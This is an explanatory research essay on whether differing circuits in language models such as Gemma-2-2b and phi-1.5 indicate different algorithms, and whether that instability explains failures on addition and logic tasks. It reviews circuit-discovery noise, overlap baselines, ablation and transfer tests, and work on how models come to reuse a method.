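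"Exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, shows how this can happen. One procedure checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two procedures always give the same answer, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses, and in these experiments examining the network's internals didn't always show this either. This problem is called non-identifiability, which means that more than one explanation would fit even unlimited data. It affects claims about algorithms as well as claims about circuits.

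Circuit discovery has a lot of ordinary noise, which more data can reduce. Méloux and colleagues traced some of this noise to the models themselves. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. When effects were estimated with edge attribution patching (EAP), the variation often exceeded the average. Wu and colleagues proved that EAP-IG, a refined version of EAP, can rank two edges in the wrong order even when their effects are additive.

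The researcher's settings can also change which circuit is found. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG twice on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how it averaged over prompts and what it substituted for disrupted activations. The two runs produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges, with only three edges in common. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of the prompts. Such instability would be expected if several circuits were equally valid, but Méloux and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove this, because noise could also produce it.

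### Similar circuits can also mislead

Similar circuits can also do different things. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, logical expressions, science questions and indirect object identification (IOI). It tests whether the circuits are consistent, meaning the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and specific, meaning a circuit matters more for its own task than the circuits for other tasks do.

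For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, about 89% of a typical prompt's circuit belonged to the task's overall circuit. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. For circuits made of individual neurons, the overlap was about 4% and the average difference in accuracy loss was 29.4 points.

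Circuits for different tasks overlapped most in their heads and MLPs in the two Gemma-2 models, including Gemma-2-2b. The overlap between any two of the six tasks was 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for logical expressions and IOI were identical. It would be unreasonable to conclude from this that the model evaluates "true and (false or true)" the same way it works out who received a drink.

The small number of MLPs mostly explains this result. Gemma-2-2b has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, and its circuits contained the highest-scoring tenth of these components, of which more than nine in ten were MLPs. Two circuits that each contained 20 of the 26 MLPs, chosen at random, would have an expected overlap of about 0.63. Changing the method changed the circuits more than changing the task did. Across the five models, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while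 circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, overlapped by 0.23.

The researchers took pairs of tasks and disabled only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks at least as much as the task itself. For addition, however, it removed 95% of the accuracy on sums and 25% on the other tasks. Some components therefore matter especially for addition, but the overall overlap between circuits does not show this.

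### How to test for a real switch

Neither low nor high overlap settles the matter, so a claim that a model has switched algorithms needs other evidence. An invented example shows how that evidence can reverse a first impression. A model gets 90% of 8+8 sums and 90% of 8+2 sums right. A researcher finds a circuit of 200 edges for each, and the two share 80 edges, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 80/320, or 0.25. It looks as if the model has two methods. The researcher then collects these results:

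| Measurement | On 8+8 sums | On 8+2 sums |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of two circuits from separate batches | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Faithfulness of the 8+8 circuit | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness of the 8+2 circuit | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Faithfulness of a circuit for an unrelated task | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy lost without the edges found only in the 8+8 circuit | 21 points | 19 points |
| Accuracy lost without the edges found only in the 8+2 circuit | 18 points | 20 points |
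| Accuracy lost without as many random edges | 2 points | 2 points |
| Success of a column sum taken from an 8+8 problem | 89% | 86% |
| Success of a column sum taken from an 8+2 problem | 85% | 88% |

1. A resampling baseline. Two circuits for the same kind of sum overlap by only 0.27 to 0.29, so 0.25 is barely lower than usual. The baseline has to match the comparison. The average overlap of 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found came from resampling the same prompts with replacement. It rose to 0.79 when they generated new ones. If the 8+8 and 8+2 circuits come from fresh problems, the baseline circuits should too.

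2. Transfer in both directions. Each circuit works almost as well on the other kind of sum, while the circuit for an unrelated task fails on both. Testing one direction isn't enough, because a larger circuit may transfer well simply by containing more of the model. The test should also keep only the edges in the circuit. Researchers often keep every output of any component that the circuit includes. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points, enough to make a very incomplete circuit look faithful.

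3. Targeted ablation, which means disabling only the edges that the two circuits don't share. Removing the edges found only in the 8+8 circuit costs 21 points on 8+8 sums, so they do matter. But it costs 19 points on 8+2 sums, so they aren't specific to 8+8 sums. If the model had a separate method for each kind of sum, the loss would fall mainly on one of them.

4. Interchange of representations. The researcher takes an intermediate result from one kind of sum and inserts it into the other. In 43,215,618 + 25, the tens column adds up to 3, and a carry from the units makes the digit 4. In 62,104,341 + 15,320,632, the tens add up to 7 and there is no carry. If the researcher moves only this 7 into the first problem, the model should add its own carry and write 8. If it writes 7, the patch has probably copied a finished digit. The model writes the predicted digit about as often when the donor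 is the other kind of sum as when it is the same kind.

5. A positive control. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on a model that is known to switch. If the circuits transfer there too, the other results mean little, because the tests can't detect a switch.

The best explanation for these test results is that the model adds both kinds of sum in the same way and the method for finding circuits picked different edges for each. A real switch would have produced circuits that fail on the other kind of sum and ablations that damage only one kind.

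The interchange is the hardest of the five tests to carry out, because the researcher must first know whether the model computes a column sum at all and, if so, where it stores it. The other four need only circuits and prompts, but none of them is conclusive alone. For example, circuits could transfer because both contain general components for reading numbers and writing digits. Neither study of addition in Gemma-2-2b reports any of the five tests for its groups of sums.

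### Whether duplicates matter anyway

Even if two circuits compute the same thing, Sun counts the duplication against the model, because simpler models have better guarantees that they will generalize. Sun says researchers interested in differences in the algorithm could extend the similarity measure with methods from causal abstraction, which test the intermediate steps of a computation, but leaves this to later work.

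This reply assumes that the model really has duplicates. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might differ: the method is noisy, several minimal circuits fit the same behaviour, or the model has several independent mechanisms. Their results directly support the first two. They are compatible with the third, the only one that involves duplicates in the model itself, but don't establish it. Even if the third were true, mechanisms that all run on every sum would be spare capacity rather than a change of method from one sum to the next.

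Sun's measure is less prone to the problem than ACDC in one respect, because a soft circuit does not require keeping one of two equivalent routes and discarding the other. Noise in the scores can still affect it.

Together, transfer and targeted ablation could show whether Sun's clusters reflect duplicate mechanisms for the same computation. If the equal-digit circuit can also solve 8+2 sums, but disabling its distinctive edges harms only equal-digit sums, the model has duplicates and Sun's objection applies. If disabling those edges harms both kinds of sum equally, as in the invented example, the model has no duplicates and the objection does not apply.

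## Whether instability explains failures to generalize

Sun proposes that unstable circuits help to explain why a model that can add some numbers fails on others. For Gemma-2-2b, the argument has four parts:

1. A model that has learned a general method of addition uses it for every kind of sum.
2. Gemma-2-2b uses different circuits for different kinds of sum.
3. Gemma-2-2b has therefore not learned a general method.
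4. That is why it gets so many sums wrong.

The conclusion in line 3 follows only if different circuits mean different methods, and the copying experiments showed that they may not. It also depends on line 1 holding without exception, but a model with two methods that both work on every sum could alternate between them and never make a mistake. Line 4 adds a causal claim, which Sun calls only a potential causal link because the evidence is that circuits and accuracy tend to change together.

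They don't always change together. In the table, "similar" means that two kinds of sum are in the same one of Sun's clusters.

| | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy changes a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Similar circuits | 2+2 (94%) and 3+3 (88%) | 7+7 (48%) and 8+8 (22%) |
| Different circuits | 8+1 (69%) and 1+8 (71%) | 6+6 (67%) and 6+7 (22%) |

A model can thus be stable and wrong, for example if its only method works poorly on long numbers, and it can be unstable without losing accuracy. The pairs above were hand-picked, so they don't rule out a general tendency for subtasks with less similar circuits to differ more in accuracy. One could test for this tendency across all 2,016 pairs of subtasks and check whether it still holds for sums of similar length. Sun compares the clusters with the accuracies but doesn't report this calculation.

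### How accuracy falls within a cluster

If the model reuses one circuit for one-digit sums, Sun expects its errors to build up in a predictable way. The model gets 95% of 1+1 sums right, so a sum that takes *n* such steps should come out right about 0.95ⁿ of the time. Sun fitted this curve to the equal-digit sums and to the sums whose second number has one digit:

$$y = b - c\,(0.95)^{ax}$$

Here *y* is the accuracy, *x* is the number of digits, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted parameters. The fit was very close in both clusters, with an R² above 0.99.

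That is less impressive than it sounds, because each curve has three free parameters and only eight points to fit. The 0.95 also doesn't constrain the fit, since *a* can stretch the curve to match any other starting rate.

A bigger problem is that accuracy falls faster as the sums get longer, dropping 1 point between 1+1 and 2+2 but 26 points between 7+7 and 8+8. If every step had the same chance of failing, accuracy would fall fastest at the start and then level off. At one step per digit, which is Sun's count, the model would get 81% of 2+2 sums right, 66% of 4+4 and 44% of 8+8, but it gets 94%, 85% and 22%. The formula can only produce growing losses if *a* is negative, which turns the decay into growth.

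Accuracy falls smoothly within the cluster, but not as it would if the model repeated one step with a fixed error rate. The shape is closer to Raju and Netrapalli's curve, which also assumes a single method, so the smooth decline is compatible with reuse. We would also expect a smooth decline if long sums were harder for the model, whatever circuits it used.

### Harmless parentheses

Sun's other main test used phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and expressions made of True, False and "not". Adding parentheses to such an expression never changes its value, so "not not True" and "not (not (True))" are both true. Yet the parentheses lowered phi-1.5's accuracy by 40% and tended to make it reverse its answer.

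To see whether the circuits differed too, Sun found circuits for expressions of various lengths, with and without parentheses, then shuffled the circuits between the two groups. The shuffled groups were significantly less stable than the originals, but they should have been about as stable if phi-1.5 used the same circuits for both kinds of expression.

Sun's explanation, that the model hasn't learned that "not" is associative, is mistaken. Only operations that combine two inputs, such as addition, can be associative, and "not" takes one. The parentheses don't change the meaning because there is only one way to read a chain of "not"s. The correction doesn't invalidate the experiment, since a competent model should still ignore the parentheses.

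When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value. "Not False and False" is false, because "not" applies first, but "not (False and False)" is true. Sun wants the circuits to differ here, and they did. They also differed after Sun added "or". In both cases phi-1.5's accuracy held up much better when parentheses were added.

The circuits therefore differed for all three sets of operators, but accuracy collapsed for only one. So stability is little use for predicting failures unless one already knows from the task whether the circuits should change. It's also doubtful that they should change when "and" is present, because a single procedure (work out the innermost parentheses, then "not", then "and") handles every expression, with or without parentheses.

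### When the model writes out its reasoning

Sun also expected chain-of-thought prompting to make circuits more stable, because it breaks a problem into steps that a model can solve with the same components. Sun tested this by having models judge statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which is false because Cazorla plays soccer. Chain of thought raised accuracy and circuit stability in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b.

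But this task has no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the questions into five groups at random. Random groups contain the same mix of questions, so their circuits should differ only because of noise. Sun acknowledges that the comparison in a sense measures the variance of the circuits. The scores vary less from sample to sample with chain of thought, but this doesn't show that the model uses one method for different kinds of question. Longer answers alone might reduce the variation, since each score then draws on the model's predictions for many more tokens.

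Detailed written steps can help a model solve addition problems longer than the examples it was given. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's Codex three solved addition problems that spelled out every step, including the rule for when to carry. The answers in these examples had at most five digits, but Codex solved problems with answers of up to 19 digits almost perfectly. With ordinary solved examples, its accuracy fell as the problems got longer.

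Codex was following the steps. Whenever its final answer was right, so were all the steps before it. When Zhou and colleagues put a mistake into every step of the examples, accuracy dropped to nearly zero, but mistakes in only a few steps lowered it little. So a model that can carry out a general method can still fail on long sums, because it doesn't use the method unless the prompt sets it out. Line 3 of the argument is therefore too strong if it means the model cannot add in a general way.

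### Other causes of the same failures

**Practice.** Models often fail on inputs longer than any they trained on. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. The models struggled with longer numbers. Gemma-2-2b has presumably seen far more short sums than long ones, but outsiders can't count either kind because Google hasn't released the training data.

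Zhou and colleagues got better results from Codex with two changes that didn't affect the arithmetic. They had it copy the remaining digits at each step and always take the last one, so it no longer had to pick out a digit at a changing position. They also found that separating the digits with commas worked better than using spaces.

**Difficulty.** A longer sum has more columns and more chances for a carry to go wrong.

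None of these three explanations alone accounts for all the results in Gemma-2-2b. Difficulty can't explain why the model does worse when the shorter number comes first, because the order doesn't change the digits or carries. It also predicts that 7+6 is easier than 7+7, but the model does worse on 7+6. Trouble lining up the digits would explain both results, but not the drop from 7+7 to 8+8, where the numbers line up equally well. Lack of practice or difficulty would explain that drop. Together, the three could produce most of the pattern even if the model never changed its method. They could also make the circuits differ, so the instability and the errors may have a common cause.

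To test line 4, researchers would need to change the stability and measure the effect on accuracy. Sun suggests doing this by training a model to match a chosen causal structure, but didn't train any models.

Better evidence supports a narrower claim, that a model tends to fail when the mechanism behind its correct answers isn't working on the problem at hand. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following by checking whether the intermediate values that drive a model's answers were present. On unfamiliar kinds of input, this check predicted whether the model would answer correctly better than features of the model with no known causal role did. The numeral circuit was informative about sums in words for a similar reason. Neither result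 requires a model to have more than one method.

### Whether duplicate methods generalize worse

Sun's objection to duplicate methods rests on guarantees from learning theory, which are weaker for rules with longer descriptions. In a standard version of the guarantee, someone fixes a code for writing rules down and then tests a rule *h* on *n* random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{|h| \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

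where |*h*| is the length of the rule in bits. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits has a true error at most 19 percentage points above its error on the examples. If the rule contains a second method of the same length, the margin rises to 26 points.

This is an upper limit on error, and a looser limit doesn't mean more errors, so the rule with two methods could still be right every time.

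The guarantee also covers only new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. It doesn't apply when a model trained mostly on short sums fails on long ones, which is the kind of failure Sun wants to explain.

Low stability also doesn't show that a model has a longer description, because Sun's similarity score doesn't measure description length. An exact copy of a circuit adds very little to the description, since "repeat the earlier part" is a short instruction. Gemma-2-2b has over two billion weights, so one more addition circuit would barely change the total.

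Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, make a related argument about model capacity. If the same function appears in *K* programming languages, a model that represents it once saves *K* − 1 copies, which creates pressure toward reuse during training. But they also point out that a model with separate copies can make the same predictions, so it needn't be any less accurate on its training data.

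### Small models that learn to reuse a method

The strongest support for line 1 comes from models whose workings researchers know in detail. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Some prompts gave the numbers directly, while others first assigned numbers to letters, as in *b* = 17, and then asked for *b* + 19.

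The training data excluded about 30% of the number pairs, whether written as numbers or as letters, and certain letters never appeared on one side of the sum. The trained model got 99.4% of the withheld pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with letters in positions not seen in training.

The model used the same module whether a prompt gave the numbers directly or through letters. Attention fetched the two numbers, looking up a letter's value where necessary, and the second layer's MLP added them. The MLP's input was nearly the same for both kinds of prompt. When Exoo and colleagues fed pairs of numbers straight into this part of the model, it got 99.94% of all possible sums right.

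Halfway through training, the same model was a clear case of a shared method giving wrong answers. It learned to add numbers first and to look up letters later. The MLP could already add, but until about step 14,500 the model failed completely on two-letter sums with *b* in second place because attention didn't fetch the value of *b*. Someone who saw only the errors might have wrongly concluded that the model had no general method of addition.

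Reuse depended on the training data. The model needed to see about a quarter of all number pairs before it could add the rest, and about one two-letter example for every five with plain numbers before it could handle letters in general. In a simplified mathematical version, Exoo and colleagues show why training leads to reuse. Once the adding module exists, a training step mainly strengthens attention to the number assigned to the right letter. The detailed analysis covers one tiny model trained only on this task.

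*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes a similar condition for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A model that knew the basic skills also had to train on combinations of them before it could use them in new and longer combinations. Performance fell when researchers withheld examples of one way of passing results between steps. Adding back examples that used it largely restored performance, and shorter examples helped more than longer ones.

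Cai and colleagues induced reuse by training a model on related tasks. They trained it on 16-digit addition and on two parts of the problem with up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries go. In the best runs, the model could then do full addition up to about 32 digits. Practice at copying the first of two long numbers didn't help, so long inputs alone weren't enough.

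They also measured how much accuracy each task lost when they disabled each attention head. In most of the related task pairs they examined, the two tasks relied on more similar heads at the points in training when addition generalized better to longer numbers. This is close to what Sun's argument predicts. But the same training could have caused both changes, and the results varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Accuracy also stayed low beyond 32 digits, which none of the tasks had covered, so sharing components didn't give the model a method that works for all lengths.

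Ordinary pretraining may have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small open model, from different points in its training on text and code, then trained each one on addition. The later versions generalized better to longer sums, even though the original model could hardly do the task.

### Reuse in larger models

The main studies of addition tested a model with about two billion parameters that had to answer immediately. Christensen and colleagues tested much larger models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, on writing programs, and treated different programming languages as versions of the same task.

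Each prompt described a program and ended with a passage that was the same for every task. After the model had read the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description. If the model could still write the program, its activations at the closing passage must have contained the task. Of the 26 models tested, the best at coding could often still write the program.

The researchers then edited those activations. To change one function into another, such as the sum of a number's digits into their product, they averaged the difference between the two functions' activations across several languages and added it to the activations for a prompt in a language left out of the average. The models generally wrote a program for the new function, in the prompt's language, that passed all six tests. Editing the function and the language together also worked when the prompt specified neither.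 The edits had no such effect on Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

These models do seem to represent what a program should compute separately from the programming language, as line 1 would predict for a general method. But the two aren't entirely separate, since in one case an edit taken from Haskell made a model write Java in a Haskell-like style. The choice of tasks also made success more likely, because the models could already do all four without the description.

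Another result is easier to connect with failures to generalize. Christensen and colleagues trained existing models on one invented algorithm, using only Python examples. The models could then sometimes write it in several other languages. If a model used a separate method for each language, training on Python should not have improved its performance in the others.

Failing to find a shared representation is weaker evidence. The researchers also trained two types of small transformer on invented data in which eight "languages" expressed the same three functions. One type could look back only eight tokens, and the other could look back at the whole text. Both types predicted the data about equally well, but the combined edits worked 99% of the time in the first type and 9% in the second. The second type can always look back at the original text, so it doesn't need to store the task in the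 closing passage and may keep its shared representation somewhere else. A claim that a model doesn't reuse a method has the same weakness if researchers have looked in only one place.

### How models respond to rewording

Another way to test whether a model has a general method is to reword a problem and see whether the model still solves it. Models did poorly on early tests of this kind. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark of grade-school word problems, in which adding one clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. In another study, changing only the formatting moved accuracy on one task by up to 76 points.

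Golsefid tested four newer models on the 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic is based on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All columns except the first give more weight to problems that differ more from the original.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Reformatted | Irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
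| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 81.2 | 68.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

Rewording lowered every model's score by less than 4 points. Irrelevant sentences caused a serious drop only for GPT-4o mini, and they test something different from rewording, because solving the problem also requires filtering out the irrelevant text.

Wording can matter more on harder problems. *Magenta* (2026) reports that when problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, were paraphrased, K2-Horizon-375B's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of a related 7-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 70%. Out of 30 problems, the larger model solved one fewer and the smaller model three fewer. Both models solved every problem in both wordings when paired with a computer proof checker.

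Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four models that answer questions about medical images were about as accurate after paraphrasing as before, but 8 to 23% of their answers changed. About as many answers must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, using text and image questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. The variants don't account for the whole drop, because a model can also give different answers to the same question. Most of the wrong answers involved reading an image, which has little to do with choosing a method for solving a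 problem.

Small models still vary a lot. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares 32 ways of presenting the same science questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B varied by 26 points, but wording accounted for only 19% of the variance, while the number of solved examples in the prompt accounted for 73%. The accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B, which is the same size, varied by 8 points, and wording accounted for 71% of the variance. Two models can therefore both look sensitive to the prompt for different reasons.

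Some apparent failures to generalize come from faulty test questions. *FormInv* (2026) reports that an automated check of 129 groups of paraphrased mathematics problems found four faulty paraphrases, and that manual reading found four more. The faulty paraphrases favored GPT-4o, which gave the expected answers to three of them while other models didn't.

None of these tests looks inside a model, so they can't show whether a changed answer comes from a changed method. A model might use one method throughout and change its answer because two answers were almost equally likely, or it might use several methods and be right every time. For models that write out their reasoning, researchers would have to compare both the written steps and the circuits between wordings the model gets right and wordings the same model gets wrong.
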